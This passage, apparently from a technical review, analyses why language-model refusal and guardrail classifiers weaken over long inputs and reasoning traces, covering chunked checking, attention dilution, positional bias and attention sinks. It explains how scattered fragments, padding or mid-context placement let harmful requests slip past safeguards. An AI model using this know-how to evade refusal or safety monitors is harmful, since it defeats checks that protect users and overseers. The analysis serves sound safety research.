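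If every $f(c_i)$ is 0, then $g(x)$ is 0 no matter what the chunks mean together. Suppose one chunk of a long input names a substance, another describes a quantity, and a third reveals that someone intends to poison a relative. A guardrail may have no reason to flag the first two, and if the third is vague enough, none of the chunks will trigger a warning. The inferred requests that Fu and colleagues used fit this pattern, as do conversations in which no single message reveals the user's intent.

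Smaller chunks make it harder to detect harm that arises only when separate parts of a text are combined, and overlapping chunks help only when those parts are close together. The lookup system reads the whole text first and could catch the combined harm then, but long texts make that reading less reliable. The *LongGuard* benchmark can't be used to measure this problem because its unsafe passages come from tests in which each sample is harmful by itself. Its gains from chunking therefore apply to local harm. Ghorbanpour and Fraser similarly object that checking texts sentence by sentence ignores how harmful content interacts with the text around it. Losing context can also cause false alarms, for instance when a chunk contains a quoted threat but not the news report that quotes it.

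In *RST-Guarder*, Zhang and Wan (2026) try to keep some of this context. They parse the text using rhetorical structure theory, which describes how parts of a text relate to one another, for example when one part elaborates on another or contrasts with it. An existing guardrail scores each segment, and the method combines the scores step by step along the parsed structure. Zhang and Wan report better detection in long answers across several benchmarks and guardrails, with significantly fewer false positives and no further training.

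Graded scores can preserve evidence that a yes-or-no verdict discards. If three segments each have a 40% estimated chance of being unsafe, none passes a 50% threshold, so the "any unsafe" rule labels the text safe. Yet if the estimates were independent, the chance that at least one segment is unsafe would be $1 - 0.6^3$, or 78%. Zhang and Wan's method is more elaborate, but it also starts from scores for separate segments. Combining scores reveals little when each segment looks entirely innocent, so the method probably helps more with ambiguous passages than with a harmful aim that is apparent only from the whole text.

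### Guardrails that read reasoning traces

A guardrail that reads only the prompt can't detect harm that first appears while the main model reasons. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) acknowledges that its detector has this limit. The detector worked on prompts to a reasoning version of Qwen3-8B, but it would miss a harmful conclusion that the model reaches only after several steps. The paper leaves how to monitor the reasoning trace as an open problem.

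Current guardrails are somewhat worse at judging reasoning traces than prompts or final answers. *TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) collected 5,000 sets of a prompt, trace and answer from two small reasoning models and from versions of them with refusal suppressed. Three larger models labeled each part by majority vote. Across 18 guardrails, the average F1 was 75.8 for prompts, 70.5 for answers and 66.3 for traces. Comparing traces with answers is fairer than comparing them with prompts, because F1 depends on the share of unsafe examples, which was nearly equal for traces and answers.

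Individual guardrails again varied widely around the average. YuFeng-XGuard-8B, the best guardrail on traces, scored 84.3 on them and 86.1 on answers, while WildGuard scored 59.6 and 69.9. Three guardrail families also explained their verdicts, but even when the verdict was right, the explanations overlapped very little with the evidence that the labeling models had marked. A correct label on a long trace is therefore only limited help to a reviewer who needs to find the harmful part.

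These results don't show that length causes the difficulty. Wu and colleagues did not break the scores down by trace length, and traces differ from answers in ways other than length. A model may describe a harmful method in its trace while explaining why it should refuse, and most guardrails were trained on prompts and answers rather than on traces. *LongGuard* does include reasoning-model outputs padded to different lengths, up to about 16,000 words, but the padding is Wikipedia text rather than further reasoning. Testing the effect of length would require natural traces of different lengths that contain similar harm, with a separate score for each length.

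## How added text draws attention away from the harmful request

The guardrails that Chen and colleagues tested put less attention on an unsafe passage as the amount of harmless filler grew, and they missed more of the harmful content. Chat and reasoning models both use softmax to compute attention, so long inputs and long traces could weaken refusal in the same way. Attention on the request does fall in reasoning models, but the experiments don't show how much of the loss of refusal this explains.

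### The arithmetic of dilution

Take a single attention head at the last token of the context. Suppose that the harmful request has $m$ tokens, the rest of the context has $n$, and the head scores each request token above each other token by the same gap $d$. (In the earlier attention formula, $d$ was the length of a vector. Here it is a difference between scores, which many papers call logits.) If the other tokens have a score of $s$, each adds $e^{s}$ to the softmax sum and each request token adds $e^{s+d}$. The request's share of attention is then

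$$\frac{m\,e^{s+d}}{m\,e^{s+d} + n\,e^{s}} = \frac{m\,e^{d}}{m\,e^{d} + n}$$

With $m = 20$ and $d = 3$, each request token gets about 20 times the weight of any other token, so the request gets as much weight as 402 other tokens. Its share of the attention is 0.67 when $n$ is 200, 0.17 at 2,000 and 0.02 at 20,000. Once $n$ is far above 402, multiplying it by ten cuts the request's share to about a tenth of what it was.

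The share stays constant only if $m e^{d}/n$ does. When the other text grows by a factor of $k$, the gap therefore has to grow by $\ln k$. To hold the share at 0.67 while $n$ goes from 200 to 20,000, $d$ must rise by $\ln 100$, or about 4.6, from 3 to 7.6. This table gives the share of a 20-token request for four gaps:

| Gap $d$ | 200 other tokens | 2,000 | 20,000 | 64,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
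| 3 | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| 5 | 0.94 | 0.60 | 0.13 | 0.04 |
| 7.6 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.67 | 0.38 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.87 |

A head with a gap of 3 puts almost no attention on the request by 20,000 tokens, while a head with a gap of 10 still puts most of its attention there at 64,000. Because length matters only through its logarithm, a moderately larger gap can offset a lot of added text.

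The effect of padding depends on its content as well as its length, because real attention heads score tokens differently, and higher-scoring tokens draw more attention away from the request. In the example, 200 added tokens that score as high as the request take as much attention as 4,000 ordinary tokens.

### The limits of softmax

Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, prove that dilution eventually affects every head whose scores stay within a fixed range. Let $\delta$ be the difference between the highest and lowest scores the head can produce, and let $N$ be the number of tokens in the context. A token's weight cannot exceed the value it would have if it got the highest possible score and the softmax sum were as small as possible. The opposite case gives a lower limit, so every weight $\alpha$ satisfies

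$$\frac{1}{N}\,e^{-\delta} \;\le\; \alpha \;\le\; \frac{1}{N}\,e^{\delta}$$

If $\delta$ stays fixed while $N$ grows, every weight shrinks toward zero.

They then show that the condition holds for a standard transformer. Its tokens come from a finite vocabulary, its feed-forward layers are continuous functions, and each attention head outputs a weighted average, which cannot lie outside the range of the values it averages. The activations and attention scores therefore stay within fixed limits at any length. As the context grows, the most attention any single token can get shrinks toward zero.

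That length depends on $e^{\delta}$, so it may be far beyond any real context. Veličković and colleagues gave about 4,000 tokens of code to two of Google's open Gemma models. The gap between the highest and lowest attention scores averaged 5.7 across heads in the 2B model and 5.8 in the 7B model, but reached 14.8 and 32.7 in some heads. If each token of a 20-token request scored 5.7 higher than every other token, the request's share of attention would be 0.60 against 4,000 other tokens and 0.09 against 64,000. With a gap of 14.8, its share would be above 0.99 even against 64,000. Xiang (2026), in *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, found even wider ranges in Pythia-160m, a small open model, with medians of 17 to 18 in three early layers and far higher in the deep ones. Xiang concludes that this type of bound is uninformative for trained models at the lengths studied.

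The problem appears at much shorter lengths when a task depends on one attention head. Veličković and colleagues trained a single-head network to pick out the largest item in sets of up to 16. Its accuracy was 98.6% with 16 items, 81.3% with 256, 53.8% with 1,024 and 12.4% with 16,384. A large language model has many heads and trains on much longer sequences, so these figures don't predict how long a context would have to be before it failed to pick out a request.

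A head can escape the limit if its scores grow with the length of the context. Nakanishi (2025), in *Scalable-Softmax Is Superior for Attention*, multiplies every score by $s \ln N$, where $s$ is a constant that the model can learn. A token that leads all others by $d$ then has the weight

$$\frac{N^{sd}}{N^{sd} + N - 1}$$

which approaches 1 as the context grows, provided that $d$ is greater than $1/s$. With $s = 0.43$ and a lead of 5, the token's weight is above 0.99 among 1,000 tokens and among 10,000. Ordinary softmax would give it 0.13 and 0.01. Nakanishi also let a small model learn for itself how its scores should depend on length, and the result was close to a logarithm, which is also what the formula for a constant share requires.

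Scaling attention scores by a larger factor isn't always better. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Critical attention scaling in long-context transformers*, prove for a simplified form of attention that scores should grow in proportion to the logarithm of the context length, $\ln N$. Attention becomes nearly uniform if the multiple of $\ln N$ is too small, and each token attends only to itself if it is too large. They list Alibaba's Qwen and YaRN, a method for extending a model's context, among the designs that already scale scores with length. *Scaling Limits of Long-Context Transformers* (2026) adds that the right growth rate depends on how the competing scores are distributed. Scaling also widens existing gaps between scores, so if an attention head scores some other text above the harmful request, scaling will move attention away from the request even faster.

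Whether a model will lose track of a harmful request at 20,000 tokens therefore depends on the gaps in the attention heads that matter for refusal. Those gaps have to be measured, because the mathematics doesn't determine them.

### The refusal signal during long unrelated reasoning

Zhao and colleagues came closest to measuring this in a reasoning model. They gave Qwen3-14B openly harmful, disguised harmful and harmless requests, each alongside the same unrelated, harmless task. They inserted reasoning about that task, cut off at six lengths from about 1,000 to 47,000 tokens, and measured the projection onto the refusal direction at the input's last token.

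The projection was near zero in the early layers and became substantial only after about layer 15. In the later layers, it fell for both types of harmful request as the reasoning grew longer, but changed little for harmless ones. GPT-OSS-20B showed a similar pattern. The request stayed the same while the unrelated text grew, so the experiment is good evidence that such text weakens this signal.

A weaker projection does not necessarily mean fewer refusals, however. Zhao and colleagues had shown that the direction controls refusal in Qwen3-14B, but they used requests from standard test sets, without 47,000 tokens of other reasoning in the context. In a very long context, the model may represent refusal partly along another direction, and the projection would then overstate the loss of refusal. Removing and adding the direction at each context length would test this.

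To see whether attention explained the fall, they compared the attention on the harmful request, $H$, with the attention on the text of the harmless task, $P$:

$$\text{attention ratio} = \frac{\sum_{t \in H} \alpha_t}{\sum_{t \in P} \alpha_t}$$

The ratio fell as the reasoning grew from 1,000 to 4,000 tokens, most clearly in layers 15 to 35, which are roughly the layers where the refusal signal is visible. But the attention data stop at 4,000 tokens, so they cover less than a tenth of the range over which the projection fell.

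Zhao and colleagues interpret the falling ratio as dilution, but dilution alone would not change it. All the weights in a head have the same softmax denominator, so it cancels:

$$\frac{\sum_{t \in H} \alpha_t}{\sum_{t \in P} \alpha_t} = \frac{\sum_{t \in H} e^{s_t}}{\sum_{t \in P} e^{s_t}}$$

The right-hand side doesn't include the scores $s_t$ of the added reasoning. Suppose the request gets 0.2 of a head's attention and the harmless task gets 0.4. If new text takes half of each, they get 0.1 and 0.2, and the ratio is still one half. A lower ratio means the scores themselves have shifted toward the harmless task. Averaging over heads can't fully explain the shift, because some individual heads show it too.

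Attention most likely shifts away from the harmful request because the query at the last token changes. After thousands of tokens of work on a task, that query probably matches the text of the task better than the harmful request. *GeoReason* (2026), a study of models that reason about satellite images, describes a similar effect, in which the query can drift away from the relevant visual evidence. It separates this drift from a second effect, in which added text can compete with the image for attention.

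The two effects can reinforce each other. In the worked example with 2,000 other tokens, lowering the gap from 3 to 2 cuts the request's share from 0.17 to 0.07. With the gap still at 3, the same drop would take about 3,400 more tokens. Reasoning about another task could therefore weaken refusal faster than the same amount of padding. Sharpening a head's attention won't remedy this if its query no longer scores the request above other tokens.

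### Removing attention heads

Zhao and colleagues next tested whether the heads with a falling ratio contribute to the refusal signal. They selected the 60 heads in layers 15 to 35 whose ratio fell most consistently as length increased. Removing six of these heads weakened the projection onto the refusal direction more than removing six random heads did. Among the selected heads, those in layers 15 to 23 had a larger effect than those in deeper layers.

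This is causal evidence that the selected heads help produce the refusal signal, but it doesn't show that their falling ratio causes the signal to weaken with length. Zhao and colleagues chose these heads because their ratio falls, so observing that decline within the group adds no further support. Random heads are also a weak comparison, since many may have little influence on the last token. A better control would use heads that attend to the request just as strongly but whose ratio stays level.

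This experiment also measured the projection rather than the number of refusals. A more direct test would restore these heads' attention on the request in a long trace to its level in a short trace, then count how many refusals return. A related intervention in the *LongGuard* guardrails restored only a small part of the lost recall.

Zhao and colleagues also inserted the reasoning themselves, and it was harmless and unrelated to the request. A trace about the request can draw attention away from the original wording but still contain the information that supports a refusal.

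### Attention to the input and the "alignment loss" measure

Yu-Hang Wu and colleagues measured how attention divides between the input and the reasoning trace while a model writes. The input's share fell as the trace grew, and they call this decline the cause of a general "alignment collapse". They argue that the share falls because a longer trace adds terms to the softmax denominator and because the models' position encoding tends to lower the scores of distant tokens.

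The measurement confirms that attention scores do not rise enough to offset the added text. But the input's share of attention would fall in almost any transformer under these conditions, including one that refused perfectly. Connecting the fall to refusal would require examining the heads that carry the refusal signal and the harmful part of the input.

The name of the study's main metric, the alignment loss rate, is misleading. It measures accuracy on mathematics and logic problems rather than refusal. If $A(L)$ is accuracy on the original problems with a reasoning limit of $L$ tokens, and $A'(L)$ is accuracy after the researchers add distracting text, then

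$$\text{ALR}(L) = \frac{A(L) - A'(L)}{A(L)}$$

The largest effect came from AIME 2024, a difficult American school mathematics competition, with each problem wrapped in a scene in which a child asks a grandparent for help. These are the results for Qwen3-14B:

| Reasoning limit | Original problems | Wrapped problems | Alignment loss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 31.7% | 28.8% | 9.2% |
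| 2,048 tokens | 40.0% | 31.7% | 20.8% |
| 4,096 tokens | 49.2% | 32.9% | 33.1% |

The loss rate more than tripled as the model's reasoning grew longer because accuracy improved much faster on the original problems than on the wrapped ones, where it rose only slightly. Longer reasoning helped less when the input contained a distraction, but it didn't make the model worse than it had been without reasoning.

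One result fits the idea of a collapse better. On a set of logic questions with an irrelevant sentence added, Qwen3-14B's accuracy fell from 79.6% to 73.3% when its token limit was raised from 2,048 to 4,096. That was still well above the 55.2% it scored without reasoning.

These tests provide little evidence about refusal, because an irrelevant sentence in a logic question has no clear counterpart in a harmful request. In the same study's safety tests, the models refused nearly all plain harmful requests with reasoning on. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their attention analysis may not capture all the causes. Repeating the input after the trace restored some refusals of disguised requests, which is better evidence that access to the original text matters.

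Dilution may also affect ordinary reasoning. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) found that open models with 7 to 120 billion parameters became less accurate when the context contained earlier reasoning, and attributed this to dilution. This makes it less likely that the problem is specific to safety training, although the content of earlier reasoning can also mislead a model.

### Information that later tokens already carry

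A request can affect the answer indirectly as well as through attention from the last token. Tokens soon after the request attend to it while its share of attention is still large, and their activations store some of its information. Later tokens can then get that information by attending to these earlier tokens. A head at the end of a long trace may give the request 2% of its attention and still receive much of the relevant information from the tokens in between.

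To measure how much this relay helps, Xiang gave small Pythia and Qwen2.5 models the same human-written text after two different prompts and tracked how far apart the activations remained. Because the text was identical, any difference had to come from the prompts. If the prompts acted only through direct attention, and attention were spread evenly, the difference would eventually shrink in proportion to $1/t$ after $t$ tokens. Beyond the first few layers of the trained models, it shrank more slowly, between about $t^{-0.55}$ and $t^{-0.7}$.

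After a hundredfold increase in length, 1% of the original difference remains if it shrinks as $1/t$, and about 6% remains if it shrinks as $t^{-0.6}$. The prompt's influence therefore fades more slowly than it would through evenly spread direct attention. Xiang also found that attention weights can misrepresent this influence, partly because some tokens receive a lot of attention without passing on anything specific to the prompt.

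In models at an early stage of training, Xiang stopped the decay by raising the prompt's attention scores enough to cancel the dilution. This supports dilution as a cause of forgetting, at least in those models. But the largest model had 1.5 billion parameters, the texts ran to about 2,000 tokens, and the prompts were ordinary sentences. The shared text was also unrelated to the prompts, whereas a reasoning trace can repeat the request in full.

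In visual reasoning, losing attention to the input late can have little effect on accuracy. Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Visual Forgetting via Take-along Visual Conditioning for Multi-modal Long CoT Reasoning*, found that a model's attention to an image gradually declined as it reasoned. When they removed the image halfway through, accuracy on a set of difficult visual mathematics problems fell only from 43.1% to 40.9%, according to *GeoReason*.

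One explanation is that the model had already written down or stored what it needed. Sun and colleagues instead see the result as a failure, in which the model stops checking an image that could still help it. Either way, the answer depended little on direct access to the image in the second half of the trace. Refusal could similarly depend little on access to the request late in the trace. In the distilled models that Yamaguchi and colleagues studied, the trace's opening sentence could determine whether the model refused, in which case later dilution would have little effect.

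The stored information doesn't have to favour refusal. If the model represents a request as an ordinary problem in the early tokens, that interpretation will carry over to later ones. Dilution should therefore weaken refusals most when the model has not yet assessed whether the request is harmful and must return to the request's wording after a lot of other text.

### Why models still refuse open requests at 64,000 tokens

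Fu and colleagues found that most models still withhold help with openly harmful requests in inputs of 64,000 tokens. At that length, with a gap of 3, a 20-token request would get less than 1% of an attention head's attention, but several features of the task can keep refusal intact.

Fu and colleagues hid each request in the text of a book and ended the input with a neutral question, so a model had to find and read the request before it could either fulfil or refuse it. Dilution therefore leads to an unsafe answer only if the model understands the request well enough to carry it out but doesn't recognize the harm well enough to refuse.

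An openly harmful sentence stands out in a novel, so some attention heads may score it far above the surrounding text. With a score gap of 10, such a head would still give the sentence 87% of its attention. The model may also detect the harm by the end of the sentence, as Zhao, Huang and colleagues found with short prompts. Later tokens could then use the result stored at that position without reassessing every word.

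The signal from blatant requests, such as the AdvBench requests in this test, can also weaken further before the model stops refusing. Suppose a model refuses whenever the strength of the harm multiplied by the request's share of attention is above 1. With a gap of 3, the model would stop refusing a borderline request with a strength of 2 after about 400 other tokens, when the request's share falls to one half. It would keep refusing a blatant one with a strength of 50 until about 20,000 other tokens.

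When the model has to infer the harmful aim, no single sentence states it, so an attention head that responds to openly harmful wording has less to respond to. Most of the weakening on these requests occurs by 16,000 tokens, which is compatible with dilution. With a gap of 3, a 20-token passage's share of attention has already fallen to about 0.02 by then, so more text can reduce it only slightly further.

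But refusals can't be weakening only because models lose access to the input. On the harmless versions that Fu and colleagues tried, models could usually still combine the scattered pieces at 64,000 tokens.

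## Positional bias and attention sinks

Dilution depends on how much other text the context contains, so in the earlier arithmetic, a 20-token request among 2,000 other tokens gets the same share of attention at the start, middle or end. Real models, however, use a passage more or less depending on its position. This is called positional bias. They also put much of their attention on tokens called attention sinks, which carry almost no information and often include the first token. Both could affect refusal, but most of the evidence comes from experiments on retrieving information, not on safety.

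### The causal mask

In a language model, each token can attend only to itself and to earlier tokens, a restriction called the causal mask. The first token can therefore influence the whole sequence, and each token after it can influence less of it.

Stacked layers compound this advantage. Take three tokens that spread their attention evenly over everything they can attend to, and ignore the rest of the network. After one layer, the third token's content comes equally from all three. But half of the second token's content now comes from the first, so after another layer the third token draws 61% of its content from the first token, 28% from the second and 11% from itself. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, prove that this continues. If $P^{(t)}_{ij}$ is the share of token $i$'s content that comes from token $j$ after $t$ layers of attention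 alone, then for every $j$ after the first

$$P^{(t)}_{ij} \le C\,(1-(j-1)\,\varepsilon)^t$$

where $C$ and $\varepsilon$ are positive constants below 1. With enough layers, only the first token would matter.

Trained models don't collapse in this way, because each layer adds its output to a token's existing activation instead of replacing it. If each of the three tokens keeps half of its old content at each layer and takes the other half from attention, then after two layers the third token's content is 32% from the first token, 24% from the second and 44% from itself. The middle token now has the least influence.

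*A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues, 2026) develops a fuller version of this calculation and compares it with the measured influence of each position in ten trained models. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average gap between prediction and measurement was 0.62 for attention alone and 0.60 for an even mix at every layer. It fell to 0.09 when the calculation used the mix measured in each layer. The predicted profiles were often U-shaped, with early and recent tokens having more influence than those in between. Most of the comparisons used texts of only 256 tokens, and the theory does not yet connect influence to task performance.

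The bias can exist before training. Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, found the same U shape in a 24-layer Qwen2 model with random weights. Training preserved the overall shape but added spikes of influence at the boundaries between documents, so a trained model can still draw on content in the middle.

### Rotary position encoding

The basic attention score compares a query with a key and ignores how far apart the two tokens are. Many current models add this information with rotary position encoding, or RoPE. It splits each query and key vector into pairs of numbers, treats each pair as an arrow in a plane, and rotates the arrow by an angle proportional to the token's position. For one pair that turns by $\theta$ per token, the score becomes

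$$\big(R(i\theta)\,q_i\big)\cdot\big(R(j\theta)\,k_j\big) = \lVert q_i\rVert\,\lVert k_j\rVert \cos\big(\varphi + (i-j)\,\theta\big), \qquad R(a) = \begin{pmatrix}\cos a & -\sin a\\ \sin a & \cos a\end{pmatrix}$$

where $\varphi$ is the angle between the query and the key before rotation. Only the distance $i-j$ remains in the formula, not the two positions.

Suppose a query and a key point the same way and contribute 3 to the score when they are close together, and the angle between them grows by 1/10,000 of a radian per token of distance. At 1,000 tokens the contribution is still 2.99, but at 10,000 it is 1.62, which cuts the distant token's weight to about a quarter of a nearby one's. Models built for long contexts often use slower rotations, so the same drop occurs at a greater distance.

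Wu and colleagues prove that slowly rotating pairs weaken links in this way, roughly in proportion to $e^{-c(i-j)^2\theta^2}$ for some constant $c$. The proof holds only until the angle reaches half a turn, or about 31,000 tokens at the speed in the example. Fast pairs complete a full turn within a few tokens, so their scores rise and fall with distance. *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?* (2024) found that Gemma 7B uses fast pairs to attend to particular relative positions, and argues that decay with distance is probably not the main reason the encoding works. A request 20,000 tokens back is therefore harder for some attention heads to attend to, but not necessarily for all. Each extra layer also counteracts the decay by adding to the advantage of early tokens.

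### Lost in the middle

In 2023, Liu and colleagues gave models a question along with several documents and varied the position of the document containing the answer. According to Chowdhury, accuracy was high when that document was near the beginning or the end and fell sharply when it was in the middle, including for GPT-3.5 and Claude. The pattern became known as "lost in the middle".

*Mitigate Position Bias in LLMs via Scaling a Single Hidden States Channel* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) traced part of Mistral-7B's positional bias to the causal mask. The researchers gave the model a list of 50 key-value pairs and asked for one value. Accuracy and attention to the right entry both dipped when that entry was in the middle of the list. The researchers then changed the mask in layers 2 to 8 so that the entry's tokens could not attend to anything before it, as if it came first. In layers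 15 to 20, where the mask was unchanged, attention to a middle entry rose almost to the level of the first one, and accuracy rose too. Giving the entry the rotary position of the last one helped less. The early layers had evidently stored information about position in the activations, which affected what later layers attended to.

More recent models vary widely. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, put a school mathematics problem either at the end or in the middle of a long input. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, when the problem moved from the end to the middle and the rest of the input consisted of other problems with worked solutions:

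| Model | 8,000 tokens | 32,000 | 64,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | −86 | −84 | −94 |
| MiMo-v2-Flash | −12 | −24 | −88 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | −8 | −16 | −32 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | −2 | −2 | −4 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | +2 | −2 | +2 |
| GLM-5.1 | 0 | +2 | +2 |

With 50 problems per condition, the small differences could be chance. When the surrounding problems had no solutions, the four newer models (the last four in the table) all lost 16 to 56 points, depending on the length. This includes the last three, which seem unaffected in the table.

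Position alone doesn't explain these losses. In the five older models, 76% of wrong answers to a problem in the middle matched the answer to one of the surrounding problems, compared with 22% when the problem was at the end, so the models often solved the wrong problem. When unrelated prose replaced the surrounding problems, three of the five stayed within four points at every length, although Qwen2.5-7B still lost about 30 points at 32,000 and 64,000 tokens.

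Distinctive information may be easy to find anywhere in the context. *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) asked Claude for facts about particular drugs and found no dip in recall for those in the middle, even with the context window 97.5% full. Training can also reduce the bias. *Make Position Uninformative* (2026) raised accuracy at the weakest position in six models, and *Revealing the Learning Dynamics of Long-Context Continual Pre-training* (2026) found that more training on long texts improved retrieval from the middle in Hunyuan-A13B.

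An openly harmful request inserted in a novel is more like a distinctive fact in unrelated prose than like one mathematics problem among hundreds, so on this evidence many current models should find it wherever it appears. Position could matter more when a harmful request is among similar harmless ones, as in an agent's long task list.

### How attention sinks form

Softmax makes each attention head's weights sum to 1, even when nothing in the context is relevant to that head. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo et al., 2025) describes a head in Gemma 7B that responds when the previous token is an apostrophe. Otherwise, the head attends to the first token, a special marker for the start of the text. The marker's value vector has a very small norm, so attending to it adds almost nothing to the activation.

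Such heads are common. In Llama 3.1, the share of heads that put at least 80% of their attention on the first token, averaged over many prompts, was 46% in the 8B model, 73% in the 70B model and 78% in the 405B model.

The sink starts in one early layer, where the first token's activation becomes very large and nearly the same for every input, according to *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026). *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) found that in later layers the first token's key points in nearly the same direction as most queries, so it gets a high attention score even though the key is short. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) removed the large activation in Llama-3.2-1B by setting a single entry of the first token's activation to a strongly negative value, and the token's share of attention in the next layer fell from 89% to 46%.

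To see what a sink does to a head's attention, return to the 20-token request whose tokens each score 3 above ordinary text, and add a first token that scores 9 above it:

| Case | Request | Other text | Sink |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sink, 2,000 other tokens | 0.17 | 0.83 | – |
| No sink, 20,000 other tokens | 0.02 | 0.98 | – |
| Sink, 2,000 other tokens | 0.04 | 0.19 | 0.77 |
| Sink, 20,000 other tokens | 0.01 | 0.70 | 0.28 |
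| Sink, 2,000 other tokens, request scores 8 above them | 0.86 | 0.03 | 0.12 |

With 2,000 other tokens, the sink receives three-quarters of the attention but leaves the ratio between the request and the other text unchanged. Because the sink's value vector is close to zero, the head's output keeps its direction and shrinks to about a quarter of its size. If the request matches the head well enough, as in the last row, most of the attention shifts from the sink to the request.

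The sink also reduces the effect of padding on the request's share of attention. Increasing the number of other tokens from 2,000 to 20,000 cuts that share by a factor of 8.5 without the sink and 2.7 with it. But the head's output still changes because attention moves from the sink to the added text, bringing in content that the sink had kept out.

### Over-mixing

Barbero and colleagues argue that attention sinks are useful because they limit how much information mixes between tokens. Attention averages information from many tokens, and after many layers the tokens' activations can become too similar to tell apart. Longer contexts make this worse. A head that attends to the sink brings in little content from other tokens, so it leaves the activations almost unchanged.

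In Gemma 7B, the team replaced one word in a prompt, such as "greatest" with "best", and tracked how far the change spread. The replacement altered the activations of other tokens much more when the prompt had no start marker. The team also trained models with about 120 million parameters on the same amount of text, cut into contexts of different lengths. Attention sinks hardly formed in models trained on 128-token contexts and were far more common in those trained on longer ones.

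The second experiment fits their explanation well. The first is weaker evidence, because removing the marker also disrupts a model in other ways. In one of their small models, trained with the marker always first, removing it raised the prediction error from 2.69 to 7.56. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* also found that completely removing sinks reduced performance, while moderately weakening them improved it.

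Limited mixing protects the activations of a harmful request from the text around it, which could help refusal, but it also limits how far information about the harm spreads to later tokens, which could hurt it.

### Designs that alter sinks

A model doesn't need to use a real token as its sink. Some designs give each head a learned number $b$ and add it to the softmax denominator:

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{e^{b} + \sum_{m \le i} e^{s_{im}}}$$

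Here $s_{ij}$ is the attention score. The weights on real tokens can now sum to less than 1, and the remainder goes to a term with no content. *Abstention and Noise Filtering* (2026) found that such a term reduced the first token's share of attention to 0.5% in a model with 124 million parameters. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B also has such a term, which receives 34 to 48% of the attention.

Gated attention instead multiplies a head's output by numbers between 0 and 1 that the model computes from the current token. This allows a head to contribute nothing, regardless of which tokens it attends to. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) found that gates of this type eliminated sinks, while gates that were fixed or depended only on position did not. This suggests that sinks normally let the model turn a head off depending on the context.

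Gates don't always remove sinks. In small models that *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) tested, a gate halved the largest activations but reduced attention to sinks by only 17%, which was within the variation between training runs. The gate also changed how well the models recalled different parts of the context. Without it, recall rose from 21% for the first quarter of the context to 36% for the last. With it, recall was 36% for the first and last quarters and 26 to 30% for the middle two. The contexts had only 768 tokens, so the result may not hold for long inputs.

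### Predictions for refusal

If positional bias weakens refusal, a model should refuse a harmful request least often when the request is in the middle of a long input. However, the model also has to find the request to fulfil it. As with dilution, position makes a model less safe only if it impairs recognition of the harm more than the ability to do the task.

The same bias could affect refusals as a reasoning trace grows. A user's request is usually near the end of the input, but each token of the trace leaves it further from the end. The trace then occupies the favoured position, so its content has more influence on whether the model refuses. Safety instructions in a system prompt stay near the beginning.

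Sinks could affect refusal in two ways. First, an attention head that responds to signs of harm may keep attending to the sink when those signs are weak or scattered, which would make implied harmful requests harder to refuse than explicit ones. Second, a sink with substantial content could add that content to many later tokens, which could strengthen or disturb the refusal signal. A learned sink term has no content to add, so it should prevent the second effect but not the first. Neither a learned sink term nor a gate removes the causal mask, so some positional bias should remain.

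These predictions assume that changes in attention can affect the decision to refuse. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026) supports this. It found that models recognize harm through attention, while the feed-forward networks in later layers produce the refusal. Restoring those networks' activity partly blocked the effect of changing attention earlier in the model.

### The evidence on refusal

Fu and colleagues tested position most directly, by placing the fragments of inferred harmful requests in one of four regions of the input: the start, the early middle, the late middle or the end. GPT-OSS-120B's share of safe answers barely changed with the region and showed no clear dip in the middle. Position therefore can't explain why this model became much less safe as inputs grew longer.

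The test does not settle the question for other models. GPT-OSS-120B could combine fragments of harmless tasks almost perfectly at every length, so it had little trouble retrieving from the middle. A model like Qwen2.5-7B, which often struggles to do so, might behave differently. Fu and colleagues also did not vary the position of explicit requests in this way, and the comparison of padding before and after an agent's task, described earlier, measured completed harmful work rather than refusals. The argument that position affects refusal therefore relies mainly on results about retrieval.

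The distance between fragments mattered more than their place, at least in one model. At medium reasoning effort, averaged over inputs of 1,000 to 16,000 tokens, the shares of safe answers were:

| Arrangement of fragments | GPT-OSS-120B | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|
| Next to each other | 86% | 74% |
| Within a quarter of the context | 68% | 73% |
| Across the whole context | 68% | 72% |

The larger model lost 18 points as soon as other text separated the fragments, but it lost no more when they were spread across the whole context rather than a quarter of it. If links weakened steadily with distance, the wider spread should have been worse. Harm may be easier to recognize when its parts are adjacent, as it would be if some attention heads respond mainly to nearby text.

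The evidence on sinks is thinner. *LLM Jailbreaks Exploit Attention Sinks*, a 2026 ICML paper, links sinks that form within the input to a disturbed refusal direction. *Surgery* (2026), which proposes a defence against harmful fine-tuning, found that sinks behave differently when a model processes harmful answers than when it processes refusals. Neither result establishes that ordinary padding or a long reasoning trace weakens refusal through sinks.

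A learned sink term does not prevent the decline. GPT-OSS-20B has one, yet it became much less safe on inferred requests as padding grew. The term might still make the decline smaller, but testing that would require two models that differ only in whether they have it. The experiments on learned sink terms and gates compared such models on attention, recall and general language ability, but not on refusal.

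## Safety training on short examples and the problem of length generalization

Dilution and positional bias come from how attention works, so they could weaken refusal in any transformer. Refusal could also weaken because the safety training examples were short, since behaviour learned on short sequences does not always carry over to longer ones. How well it carries over is called length generalization, and in transformers it varies greatly from task to task.

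### Copying beyond the trained length

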